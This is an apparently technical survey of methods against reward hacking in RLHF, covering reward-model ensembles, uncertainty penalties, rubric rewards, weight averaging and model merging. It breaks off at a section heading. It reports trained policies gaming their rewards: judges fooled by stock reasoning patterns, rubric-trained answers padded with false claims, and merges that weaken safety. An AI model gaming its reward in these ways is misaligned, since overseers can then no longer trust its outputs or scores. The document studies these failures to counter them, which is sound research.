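Five full reward models take five times the memory of one. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, reduced the memory needed with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the pretrained weights and learns a small correction to them, the product BA of two thin matrices. Every member of the ensemble shares the frozen weights and has its own correction. A rank-8 correction to a 1,000 × 1,000 weight matrix takes 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

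Members built this way were too similar for their disagreement to be informative, so the researchers rewarded diversity during training. They stacked the members' A matrices and divided the sum of the stack's singular values by its overall size (the Frobenius norm). For two members whose A matrices are single rows of length 1, this ratio is 1 if the rows are identical and about 1.41 if they are at right angles. A higher ratio means the corrections respond to more varied features of the input. It doesn't guarantee that the members make different mistakes, since two members could detect length through different features and both reward it.

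Zhai and colleagues then subtracted the standard deviation of the ensemble members' rewards from the reward. They argue that the KL penalty alone is not enough, because it can become a small bonus for a bad answer. If the policy has halved the answer's probability but still writes it, the penalty scales with the logarithm of ½, which is negative. A reward model that overrates the answer can then make the policy more likely to write it again. In tests on summaries and dialogue, with policies of 1.3 and 7 billion parameters, they found the uncertainty penalty key to reducing overoptimisation.

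*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) shared even more of the model between ensemble members, using one 1.3-billion-parameter reward model with three output layers. This ensemble also countered the overoptimisation that occurred with a single output layer, as measured by a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model.

### How much pessimism?

Researchers had mostly chosen the rule and the value of λ by trial and error. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive them from one formula. They start from a distributional reward model, which outputs a probability distribution over an answer's reward instead of a single score. An ensemble is a crude version, with each member's score equally likely. An imaginary adversary may then shift the probabilities to make the expected reward as low as possible, but pays b points per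 unit of KL divergence from the original distribution. The resulting reward is

R = −b log(average of exp(−rᵢ/b))

When b is very large, the adversary leaves the probabilities almost unchanged, and R approaches the mean. As b approaches zero, the adversary puts all the probability on the lowest score, and R approaches the minimum. If the rewards are normally distributed with mean m and variance V, R is exactly m − V/(2b), which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2b).

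The formula also shows a weakness of the variance penalty. In the earlier table, answer A got 0.6 points after the penalty, although no member scored it below 4. The variance penalty lowers an answer's result as much for one unusually high score as for an equally unusual low one. With b = 1, which corresponds to the same λ of ½, the exact formula gives A 5.1 points and C 5.4.

Hahami and colleagues propose setting b to the weight of the KL penalty, which would leave no λ to tune. With the weight of 0.01 that Coste and colleagues used in their experiments, λ would be 50, but they report using 0.1 and 0.5. Hahami and colleagues accept that the two weights needn't be equal, and suggest that a tuned λ may be making up for badly calibrated variances. The variance estimates are rough, with a typical error of about 71% for an ensemble of five. The proposal is theoretical and still needs an experimental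 test.

The derivation also shows that uncertainty alone doesn't justify pessimism. With standard Bayesian averaging over the possible rewards and no adversary, the sign of the variance term flips, and the result for normally distributed rewards becomes m + V/(2b). Uncertainty then makes an answer more attractive. The argument for pessimism therefore depends on expecting the policy to exploit the reward model's errors.

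### Pessimism without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no reward models to combine. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) combines policies instead. Its method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into separate parts and trains one policy on each, using low-rank corrections. Apart from a scaling factor for each prompt, it then gives each answer the lowest probability any of these policies assigns it, and rescales these values to sum to 1.

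Suppose one policy gives three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Averaging would slightly favour the two disputed answers, at 0.35 each. Taking the lower probability for each answer gives 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, which rescale to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, so the answer that both policies find acceptable becomes the most likely. To sample from this distribution, PEPO can draw an answer from one member and keep it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any member gives that answer, divided by the probability the drawing member gives it. In this example it would keep half its draws. In their main experiments, Barla and colleagues used a faster approximation that works one token at a time.

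PEPO has a proven guarantee for a simplified setting with a finite list of prompts and answers. To compete with a given good policy, it needs data covering the answers that policy would give, whereas the guarantees for ordinary DPO require data on all possible answers. The proof assumes that the labels reflect the true reward apart from random variation, so a bias shared by the labellers would count as part of the true reward.

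Ordinary DPO improved for a few epochs (passes through the data) and then deteriorated, while PEPO levelled off. At their best epochs, PEPO's answers beat the starting model's 76.1% of the time for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 87.2% for Mistral-7B, compared with 70.7% and 82.8% for the better of two rival pessimistic methods. Barla and colleagues also report gains over DPO at 34 billion parameters. Two or three ensemble members were enough, and on two of the models adding more made the results worse because each member had less data to learn from.

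*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) found that keeping a policy closer to its starting model while it learned from fixed data amplified reward hacking when the policy later trained on a live reward. An ensemble of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models supplied that reward. This kind of conservative early training is commonly assumed to make the later stage safer.

### A rival that needs only one reward model

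Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimate reliability from a single reward model. In the training method they build on, the policy writes several answers to a prompt. Answers that score above the group's average become likelier, and those below it become less likely. An error in the reward model is especially harmful if it puts an answer on the wrong side of the average. Ono and colleagues therefore calculate how much the reward model's final layer would have to change to move the answer across:

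distance to flip = |score − average score| / distance from the average features

The final layer computes the score from numbers called features. Suppose two answers both score 2 points above average, but their features lie 4 and 20 units from the average. Their distances to flip are 2/4 = 0.5 and 2/20 = 0.1. The method, SignCert-PO, multiplies each answer's effect on training by 1 − ε/(distance to flip). With ε = 0.2, the multipliers are 0.6 and −1, so training makes the second answer less likely despite its above-average score.

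The table gives the percentage of answers that a gold model rated above reference answers. The ensemble used three reward models and penalised disagreement among them.

| Task and policy | Before training | One reward model | Ensemble | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 60.0 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 66.0 |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 72.0 |
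| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 91.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 48.6 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 50.8 |

On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, the ensemble kept quality near its starting level, while the single reward model lowered it. On TL;DR, the ensemble did worse than one reward model in every comparison, contrary to what Coste and colleagues had found. The ensemble's members were smaller than the single reward model to keep the total size comparable, but using three full-size members did no better with Pythia 1B (5.9%). This is weak evidence against ensembles, because four of the six ensemble results come from a single run and the designers of a competing method ran the tests.

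Stopping early would also have recovered much of SignCert-PO's largest lead. With Pythia 1B, training on one reward model reached 55.8% before collapsing to 21.0%, while SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1%. But knowing when to stop requires a trustworthy judge, which engineers lack. With a larger policy of 6.9 billion parameters, the lead was small, at 89.0% against 87.3%, and Ono and colleagues didn't run an ensemble at that size. Like ensembles, their method can't catch a reward model that has firmly learned to favour long answers, because small changes to the model's final layer won't reveal the mistake.

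### Judges from different families

Eisenstein and colleagues varied only the seeds of one kind of language model. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) combined four language models from different developers as judges: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, SmolLM3 and Mistral-Nemo. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote solutions to school math problems. Without seeing the true answer, each judge assigned a probability to "Yes" when asked whether the model's answer was correct. The reward was the average logarithm of these probabilities.

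This average is already fairly pessimistic. If three judges give "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives it 1%, the reward is the same as if all four had given it 31%. Even so, using four judges only made the reward smoother. Accuracy rose at first and then fell while the reward kept climbing, as it had with a single judge. The policy had learned stock patterns of reasoning that most of the judges accepted even when the solution was wrong. With one judge, typical tricks included repeating the final answer and stating that it was the only logical conclusion.

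A small amount of outside information worked much better. The researchers went back to using the policy's own model as the only judge and gave it the correct answers to a fraction of the training problems. With 10% of the answers, accuracy stayed stable through extended training, and with 1% it declined only slightly.

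## Does rewarding several different things help more than rewarding one?

Scores for helpfulness, honesty and brevity measure different qualities, so they aren't meant to agree the way the scores of an ensemble's members are. To combine them, engineers must decide how much of one quality to give up for more of another.

Separate criteria make a reward harder to game if a policy can't make up for failing one criterion by excelling at another. But they don't protect a quality that no criterion covers, and policies have learned to game rubrics with more than twenty criteria per question.

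### When one quality can pay for another

The most common method is a weighted sum, which multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, show how this can go wrong. They call an answer good on some quality if people would prefer it to a reference answer, and they use the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the difference between the two answers' scores into the probability that the answer is good. The first two rows of the table are their example, and the third is a more extreme case added for this report. Both qualities have equal weight, and the reference answers score zero.

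| Answer | Chance of being helpful | Chance of being harmless | Sum of raw scores | Chance of being both | Sum of transformed scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 90% | 90% | 4.39 | 81% | −0.21 |
| Lopsided | 45% | 99% | 4.39 | 45% | −0.81 |
| Reckless | 99.9% | 20% | 5.52 | 20% | −1.61 |

The raw sum gives the balanced and lopsided answers the same score and ranks the reckless answer highest. No fixed weights put the balanced answer first, because it beats the lopsided one only if helpfulness gets more than half of the weight, and it beats the reckless one only if helpfulness gets less than about 43%. Whatever the weights, a high enough score on one quality can outweigh a failure on the other.

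Wang and colleagues derive a better rule from what the training should achieve. Suppose the policy should keep its original style but write only good answers. The new probability of each answer should then be its starting probability times the chance that it is good, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Training with a KL penalty of weight 1 produces the starting probability times exp(reward), also rescaled. The two match if the reward is the logarithm of the chance that the answer is good:

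reward = log(1 / (1 + exp(reference score − score)))

This is the log-sigmoid transform. If the judgments of the two qualities are independent for a given answer, the chance of passing both is the product of the two chances, and the logarithm of that product is the sum of the transformed scores. Adding the transformed scores therefore works like requiring an answer to meet all the criteria. In the example, training on the raw sum would roughly triple the reckless answer's likelihood relative to the balanced one. Training on the transformed sum would reduce that relative likelihood to a quarter of its original value.

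The independence assumption fails when criteria overlap. If two criteria are the same question in different words, an answer with a 90% chance of passing one has a 90% chance of passing both, but the sum corresponds to 81%.

The transform also helps with a single reward, because improving an answer that is already good adds little to its transformed score. Raising an answer's chance of beating the reference from 99% to 99.9% makes the policy ten times as likely to produce it under the raw score, but only 1.01 times as likely under the transformed one. The policy therefore gains little from pushing scores into the range where the reward model is unreliable.

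Wang and colleagues tested the method on dialogues, with one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. They compared the transformed sum with the best of nine weightings of the raw sum. An answer counted as a success if it scored above the starting model's median on both qualities. The transformed sum did better in best-of-n selection and in reinforcement learning. It was already ahead when the policy had moved little from the starting model and had hardly begun to exploit the reward models, which suggests that requiring both qualities helped in itself. Its lead grew as the policy moved further and the raw sum's results deteriorated. However, the test measured success on both qualities at once, which is what the transform is designed to improve. Also, the evaluator was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that such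 evaluators miss some reward hacking.

### Rewarding a quality only up to a point

Engineers can also stop rewarding a quality once it reaches a threshold. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely a reply's wording matched a reference reply. The other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. When the researchers trained on either reward alone, a separate quality score rose and then fell. This score averaged other automatic measures of wording and diversity and did not measure human preference.

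The researchers then fitted a surface of quality against both rewards. Quality did not peak at the two turning points they had found by training on one reward at a time. They attribute the shift to correlation between the rewards, since training on one also changes the other. Thresholds taken from the joint peak worked better than thresholds found separately. But the researchers studied only one pair of rewards, so we don't know how far a stronger correlation would move the thresholds, or in which direction.

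The constrained runs used thresholds of 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent. The main training objective was to keep the policy close to the starting model, and each reward had a weight that rose while the reward was below its threshold and fell while it was above. In the most successful version, the weight could become negative and push the reward back down. In another version, it could only fall to zero, and the intent score drifted past its threshold as training continued. Both versions beat fixed weights chosen from ten trial runs. Raising or lowering the thresholds by 10% made the final results worse.

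Stopping the whole run early is a poor substitute for separate thresholds, because the two rewards stop being useful at different times. But to find the thresholds, Moskovitz and colleagues needed some access to the true evaluation, which is expensive if people have to do it.

### Learning from several standards, rewarding one

A reward model can also learn about several qualities during training and still give the policy a single score. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, put two output layers on one language model. They trained one layer on ordinary comparisons and the other on numerical ratings of attributes such as correctness, coherence and verbosity. Both kinds of data shaped the language model that the layers shared.

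The table gives scores on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models rate the better of two answers higher. All the models use Gemma 2B, and the joint model's scores come from its comparison layer alone.

| Training comparisons | One ordinary reward model | Ensemble of three | Joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 64.2 | 65.2 | 71.0 |
| 400,000 | 68.2 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

With 40,000 comparisons, the largest gain was on safety questions, from 66.2 to 81.1. Joint training also helped the attribute layer, whose RewardBench score on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model rose to 79.9, from 66.0 when trained alone.

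The joint model was also harder to exploit. Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train policies on familiar kinds of prompts, and scored them with a gold reward model. Scores rose and then fell for policies trained with an ordinary reward model, but kept rising for those trained with the joint one. Averaging the attribute scores into the reward made little further difference, which suggests that the ratings helped mainly by improving what the network learned, for instance by separating correctness from length where the two were correlated in the comparisons. When the researchers instead trained two separate models and averaged their outputs, best-of-n selection did worse than with the ordinary reward model alone, because the separate attribute model was weak.

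### Rubrics with many criteria

Rubrics take the use of separate criteria furthest. Each prompt has its own list of criteria, and a language model called the verifier marks each one as met or not. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy this way on medical and science questions. They checked the results with the stronger models GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

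A weak verifier gave credit too easily. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the policy had newly earned credit. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier on medical questions, all three stronger models rejected 39% of these credits early in training and 65% later. A common mistake was passing an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. With GPT-OSS-120B, a better verifier, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%.

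Training with a better verifier didn't solve the problem. When the three stronger models judged by the rubric, they preferred the trained medical policy's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

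The rubrics averaged about 26 criteria per prompt, but 90.2% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% rewarded verified correctness or leaving something out. Listing what an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble. The policy wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of the claims were false. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this evidence is correlational, and they trained each main configuration only once.

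*Rubric Dropout* tests a simple countermeasure, which is to ignore a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. All answers to a prompt are scored on the same reduced list, so their scores remain comparable. An answer that is better on many criteria still usually wins, while one that depends on a single trick is rewarded less reliably. On science questions with an 8-billion-parameter policy, dropping about half the criteria raised the average score that a stronger judge gave late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%. The score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout.

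Randomly dropping criteria offers less protection when some criteria repeat others. If three criteria state the same requirement and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria as a block raises this to 50%, and doing so improved the results further. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs defects in the rubric before training.

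### How closely must the criteria match the real goal?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two rewards hackable if some change of policy raises the expected value of one and lowers that of the other. They prove that when policies can randomise freely, any two rewards are hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score.

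A small example shows why. Suppose three answers have true values of 0, 5 and 10, and a proxy scores them 0, 6 and 10. The proxy ranks the answers correctly. Now compare a policy that always gives the middle answer with one that gives the best answer 55% of the time and the worst answer otherwise:

| Policy | Expected true value | Expected proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| Always the middle answer | 5 | 6 |
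| Best answer 55%, worst 45% | 5.5 | 5.5 |

The middle answer is worth as much as a 50% chance of the best answer by the true values, but as much as a 60% chance by the proxy. Switching to the middle answer from any mixture that gives the best answer between 50% and 60% of the time therefore raises the proxy but lowers the true value. The proof for policies that can remember the past generalises this example.

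A weighted sum of a hundred criteria is still a single reward, and so is a sum of log-sigmoid scores. By this standard, adding a criterion makes the total safe to optimise only if the new total ranks every policy exactly as the true goal does. The requirement remains even if we consider only near-optimal policies.

The requirement is looser if an agent has a limited set of policies. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for someone who values all three equally. Rewarding it for the attic and the bedroom is safe, because it never prefers a less valuable set of rooms. If the reward covers only the attic, the robot prefers cleaning the attic to cleaning both other rooms. Rewarding every room can also fail. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 3, equal rewards lead the robot to choose the attic and bedroom,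 worth 2.5 together, over the kitchen.

The theorem shows that a harmful change exists, not that training will find it or that the harm will be large. Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict. An extra criterion may therefore make a reward much safer in practice.

### The cost of leaving one thing out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies how much harm an agent can do by continually improving a proxy that covers only some of the attributes of the world people care about. In the paper's model, these attributes compete for limited resources, so if an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the agent could reduce it and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded one. If the agent reaches a stable state, every omitted attribute is therefore at its minimum, however many others the proxy includes.

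For example, suppose an agent divides 1,600 hours among 100 tasks, and each task is worth the base-2 logarithm of its hours. An even split gives each task 16 hours and 4 points. If the proxy omits one task, the agent moves that task's hours to the other 99, which together gain less than 1.5 points. The omitted task loses 4 points if it must still get at least one hour, and about 14 if its minimum is a thousandth of an hour. As the minimum approaches zero, the loss grows without limit. Leaving out an attribute does much less harm if even its lowest level is tolerable, or if it doesn't compete with the others. In the medical experiment, conciseness competed directly with completeness and fell the most.

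*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends this model and finds conditions under which a proxy can be catastrophic even when it includes every attribute people care about.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, in theory, people can get better results if they regularly change which attributes the agent optimises as the state of the world changes. *MetaRubric* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models by revising and reweighting a rubric's criteria during training in response to the policy's errors.

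## What happens when separately trained models are averaged into one?

Engineers can average the parameters of several reward models instead of their scores. This method, called weight averaging, combines networks of the same design into one network of the same size, so five averaged reward models take no more compute to run than one. The combined model mostly keeps what the original models have in common. Averaging therefore removes some errors peculiar to one model, but it leaves shared flaws in place and can erase a good quality that only one model had.

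### Averaging weights and averaging outputs

Suppose a reward model scores answers only by length, giving w points per hundred words. If one such model has w = 0.8 and another has w = 1.2, averaging their parameters produces a model with w = 1, which gives every answer the average of the two models' scores. Averaging parameters is equivalent to averaging outputs whenever the output is linear in the parameters.

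In a network with several layers, parameters multiply one another. In the smallest example, one parameter, f, multiplies the input x, and a second, w, multiplies the result, so the output is wfx.

| Model A | Model B | Average of the outputs | Output of the averaged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = 1, w = 1.1 | f = 1.1, w = 1 | 1.1x | 1.1025x |
| f = 1, w = 1 | f = −1, w = −1 | x | 0 |
| f = 1, w = 1 | f = 0, w = 0 | 0.5x | 0.25x |

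The gap between the last two columns is always a quarter of the product of the differences in f and w, so it is tiny for models that are close together. In the second row, both models compute the same thing, but their average computes nothing. Networks trained from scratch have this problem on a large scale, because two networks can store the same skill in different places.

Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model can usually be averaged successfully, since they start with their skills in the same places and don't move far. Often, every model on the straight line between two such models is also good, a property called linear mode connectivity. If one model is 75% accurate and the other 77%, the model halfway between them should be at least 76% accurate. The reasons are not fully understood, and the survey *Model Merging in LLMs, MLLMs, and Beyond* (2024) describes the explanations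 as largely empirical.

### Averaging reward models

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) were the first to average the weights of reward models, in *WARM*. They fine-tuned each reward model from the same pretrained language model, but with the comparisons in a different order and slightly different training settings. Some also started from different checkpoints (saved versions) of one earlier fine-tuning run. Averaging checkpoints from a single reward-model run worked less well, because the early checkpoints were less accurate and the late ones were too similar.

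The task was to summarise Reddit posts. A large language model, PaLM-L, labelled the better summary in each pair, and much smaller reward models learned from its labels. On summaries from new policies, averaging the reward models' weights gave nearly the same accuracy as averaging their outputs. But when the researchers swapped 25% of the training labels, the weight-averaged model reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than the output ensemble did. It was slightly less accurate on the correctly labelled training pairs but more accurate on new summaries.

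The third row of the table suggests why. Suppose each training run learns some feature with probability p, setting both f and w to 1 if it does and to 0 if it doesn't. Over many runs, averaging the outputs gives the feature a weight of p. Averaging the parameters sets f and w to p each, so the feature's weight, which is their product, is p². The weight of a feature that 90% of runs learn falls only from 0.9 to 0.81, while the weight of one that 20% learn falls from 0.2 to 0.04. Ramé and colleagues argue that runs memorise wrong labels through rarely learned features, which weight averaging suppresses. Their derivation assumes a simple two-layer model with cleanly separated features.

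A policy trained against a reward model averaged from six wrote summaries that beat the starting policy's 99.8% of the time after 3,500 training steps. Its summaries also beat those of a policy trained on the best single reward model 79.4% of the time. In best-of-n selection, the summary chosen by the averaged model beat a random one up to 92.5% of the time.

PaLM-L judged these contests as well as labelling the training data, so any bias in its labels would have counted as quality. Measured by a separate, larger reward model, quality still fell eventually, though later than with a single reward model. Averaging ten models instead of six delayed the fall further but didn't raise the peak. Averaging the weights of two models also worked better than averaging the outputs of two. The researchers didn't run larger output ensembles, because of the cost.

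### When the shared feature is a flaw

The p² argument applies to good and bad features alike, so the mechanism that removes noise can also make a shared flaw more dominant. Suppose every run learns to reward length, but only 60% also learn to check a summary's facts. Length keeps its full weight of 1. Averaging outputs gives fact-checking a weight of 0.6, but averaging parameters gives it only 0.36, so length counts almost three times as much as fact-checking instead of 1.7 times as much.

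Ramé and colleagues accept that if each model relies mainly on length, the averaged model probably will too. Their experiment with swapped labels couldn't reveal this problem because random swaps, like those in Coste and colleagues' simulation, have no pattern that every run could learn.

Weight averaging also rules out the most useful kind of variety that Eisenstein and colleagues found, which comes from separate pretraining runs, because reward models from different runs lack the shared start that averaging needs. The models have to be close enough for their average to work, which limits how different their errors can be. An averaged model gives only one score, so engineers can't penalise disagreement between the original models. They could average weights within each pretraining run and then average the scores across runs, but they would have to run one model per pretraining run.

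### Averaging policies with different goals

Weight averaging can also combine policies trained on different rewards. In *Rewarded soups*, Ramé, Couairon and colleagues (2023) trained one policy for each reward, all from the same starting model, then mixed the parameters in proportions λ and 1 − λ. Changing λ shifts the balance between the two rewards without retraining, whereas the usual method trains a separate policy for each balance.

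A policy with a single parameter θ shows how averaging can work. Let the first reward be −θ² and the second −(θ − 2)². Training on the first alone gives θ = 0, with rewards of 0 and −4, and training on the second alone gives θ = 2, with rewards of −4 and 0. The averaged policy has θ = 1 and gets −1 on both rewards, which is better than the average of −2 from choosing between the two policies at random. It is also the best policy for an equal mix of the rewards. Ramé and colleagues prove that something similar holds approximately for quadratic rewards, a reasonable assumption while the policies stay close together.

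In experiments with LLaMA-7b, a 7-billion-parameter language model, one reward favoured complete summaries and the other factual ones. The mixed policies achieved nearly the same trade-offs between the two rewards as policies trained separately on different mixtures of them. On a measure of distance from an ideal result, where lower is better, the mixed policies scored 0.367 for news articles and 1.176 for Reddit posts, compared with 0.340 and 1.186 for the separately trained policies.

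This makes it possible to correct a badly chosen balance between the rewards after training. If users want some weighted sum of the rewards, and the mixed policies are the best available, then one of those policies is optimal for them. But finding it requires a trustworthy test of what users want, and changing λ cannot add a quality that neither reward measured.

### Training experts together, then merging them

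In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) create the variety inside one reward model. They copy some of its layers into eight "experts", which start out identical. One expert processes every token (a word or part of a word), and a router selects two, four or six of the other seven to process it as well. After training the model on human preferences, they average the experts back into a model of the original size. The always-active expert gets 75% of the weight. The other seven divide the remaining 25% in proportions learned from 1,000 comparisons, though the learning was so brief that the shares probably stayed nearly equal.

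The policies had 1.1 billion parameters, and a larger gold model scored them. With an ordinary reward model, the gold score rose early and then collapsed. With the merged experts, it also fell after its peak but finished much higher. The versions trained with four or six active experts generally did better than both an output ensemble of four reward models and a WARM average of three. Training the merged model took about twice as long as training one reward model, while the ensemble took four times as long. The merged model ran as fast as an ordinary one.

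The advantage over ensembles was smaller when another language model, GPT-4.1 nano, compared the policies' answers. The six-expert version won 22.0% of comparisons against the score-averaging ensemble, lost 17.6% and tied the rest. The four-expert version won 11.8% and lost 17.1%. The reward models were also weak. On one set of human judgments about helpfulness, the ordinary model picked the preferred answer only 44.6% of the time, which is worse than chance, and the six-expert version did so 57.6% of the time.

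Merging may not have made the reward harder to exploit. In Fu and Xue's experiments with six active experts, the unmerged version's gold score generally kept rising throughout training, while the merged version's score reached a higher peak and then declined. The result also depended heavily on the weight of the shared expert. At 10%, the policy clearly hacked the reward, and at 90% it had the lowest final gold score. The gold model also shared the reward models' preference data, which can hide reward hacking.

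### Helpful, honest and harmless

Engineers who want a model with several good qualities can train one model on mixed data or merge models trained separately for each quality. In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared these approaches on two language models. They trained five versions of each model on different preference data, covering helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and two combinations of these. The table gives the average percentage improvement over the original model across the three qualities.

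| Method | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the separately trained models | 9.68 | 0.39 |
| Best data mixture | 10.16 | 1.53 |
| Plain weight averaging | 7.39 | 0.04 |
| Rewarded soup | 9.60 | −0.16 |
| TSVM | 13.00 | 2.45 |
| RESM | 14.97 | 3.36 |

Yang and colleagues found that plain averaging and rewarded soups did worse than both the best data mixture and the best separately trained model. The two methods that did better, TSVM and their own RESM, first break each model's parameter changes into their main directions and then reduce the overlap between models. RESM also gives less weight to changes that look like noise in the preference data, which they found accumulated as they merged more models.

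The large gains on Llama come mostly from one test. About three quarters of RESM's total improvement was in harmlessness, where the score on OR-Bench, a test of how a model handles refusals, rose from 27.0 to 69.3. The score on SaladBench, a more general safety test, fell from 91.2 to 89.9. Mistral started at 74.7 on OR-Bench, so it had much less room to improve.

### What happens to safety

A merged model can lose safety that most of the original models had. *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues, 2024) showed that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can compromise the result, as recounted in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026). A majority of aligned models doesn't guarantee an aligned result because averaging combines the models' parameters, not their behaviour. It includes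 the same fraction of each model's parameter changes, and a small fraction of a large change may be enough to alter what the merged model does.

Choudhary and colleagues found that merging two models may not preserve the skills of both, even when both skills concern safety. They trained one copy of Gemma 3, a model with 1 billion parameters, to grade how harmful a medical request was on a four-level scale, and another to refuse harmful requests disguised to get past its safeguards. DARE-TIES, in the table, is a merging method that randomly drops many of the changes training made to the weights and resolves conflicts in favour of the larger ones.

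| Model | Harm graded correctly (%) | Harmful requests refused (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to grade harm | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Plain average | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 |
| Plain average, equal training data | 10.5 | 58.8 | 81.9 |

The merged models kept most of the refusals but almost none of the ability to grade harm. The two sets of parameter changes were nearly at right angles, so they didn't simply cancel out. But the changes from refusal training were four to five times as large as those from grading training in every layer, partly because the refusal model had trained on about 29 times as much data. Averaging halved both sets of changes, which left enough of the larger set to produce refusals but too little of the smaller one to grade harm.

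When the researchers gave both copies the same amount of data, plain averaging still lost the grading skill and also lost many of the refusals, so data size wasn't the whole explanation. With equal data, DARE-TIES graded 20.0% of requests correctly but refused only 29.2% of the harmful ones. These results come from one small model and one pair of skills, and every merge weighted the two copies equally. Other weights might preserve more of both skills. *TPMM-DPO* (2026), which merges models during repeated rounds of preference training, treats the choice of weights as central.

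Merging can also make models safer. In *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues started with models specialised in medicine and finance. Adding the parameter changes from a model trained to be safe made these models safer with little loss of expertise. However, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that subtracting the changes made by safety training can recover an unsafe model.

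*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged instruction-trained models with the base models they came from. Scores on a test of toxic language fell towards the base models' level, while scores on a test of hazardous knowledge stayed nearly flat. The paper argues that such a merge is inherently at least as safe as the base model, which anyone can already download. The measurements are reassuring, but averaging does not guarantee this, because a merged model can behave unlike either of the originals. *AlignMerge* (2025) gives examples in which plain merging made models leak technical hints in reply to harmful requests and perform worse at ordinary tasks.

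Benchmark scores can miss damage caused by merging. *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge* tested three merging methods on sixteen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and found that text quality could break down even when overall performance seemed to improve.

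## How are the judgments of models trained on different values fused?

Engineers can also leave separately trained models as they are and combine their answers, scores or rankings. Unlike weight averaging, this doesn't require the models to share a design or a starting point. In the main experiments, fused answers resembled human reference answers more closely than any single model's did. But the experiments didn't test whether a fused value survives strong optimisation or a new kind of situation. Some of the methods aim instead to represent people who disagree.

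### Five models and one classifier

Wu, Bouneffouf and Hsu (2026), in *Enhancing Value Alignment of LLMs with Multi-Agent System and Combinatorial Fusion*, built a system called VAS-CFA. They made five copies of a 12-billion-parameter language model and trained each on a different moral value: authority, care, fairness, loyalty or sanctity. The training data came from the Moral Integrity Corpus, which has about 114,000 questions and replies, with human-revised answers and labels for the moral values involved.

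The system answers a question in four steps:

1. Each of the five models writes an answer.
2. Another language model, GPT-4.1 nano, splits the answers into short statements that each make one moral claim.
3. A small classifier gives every claim five scores, one for each value.
4. A fusion rule combines the scores and selects a claim, which a language model then rewrites as an answer.

The five models supply the candidates, but one classifier produces all five scores. It uses a single encoder, so a phrase that misleads the encoder can distort all five. The classifier was also trained only on the human-revised answers, so it could learn which values an answer concerns but had no examples of answers that violate them.

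### Scores or ranks

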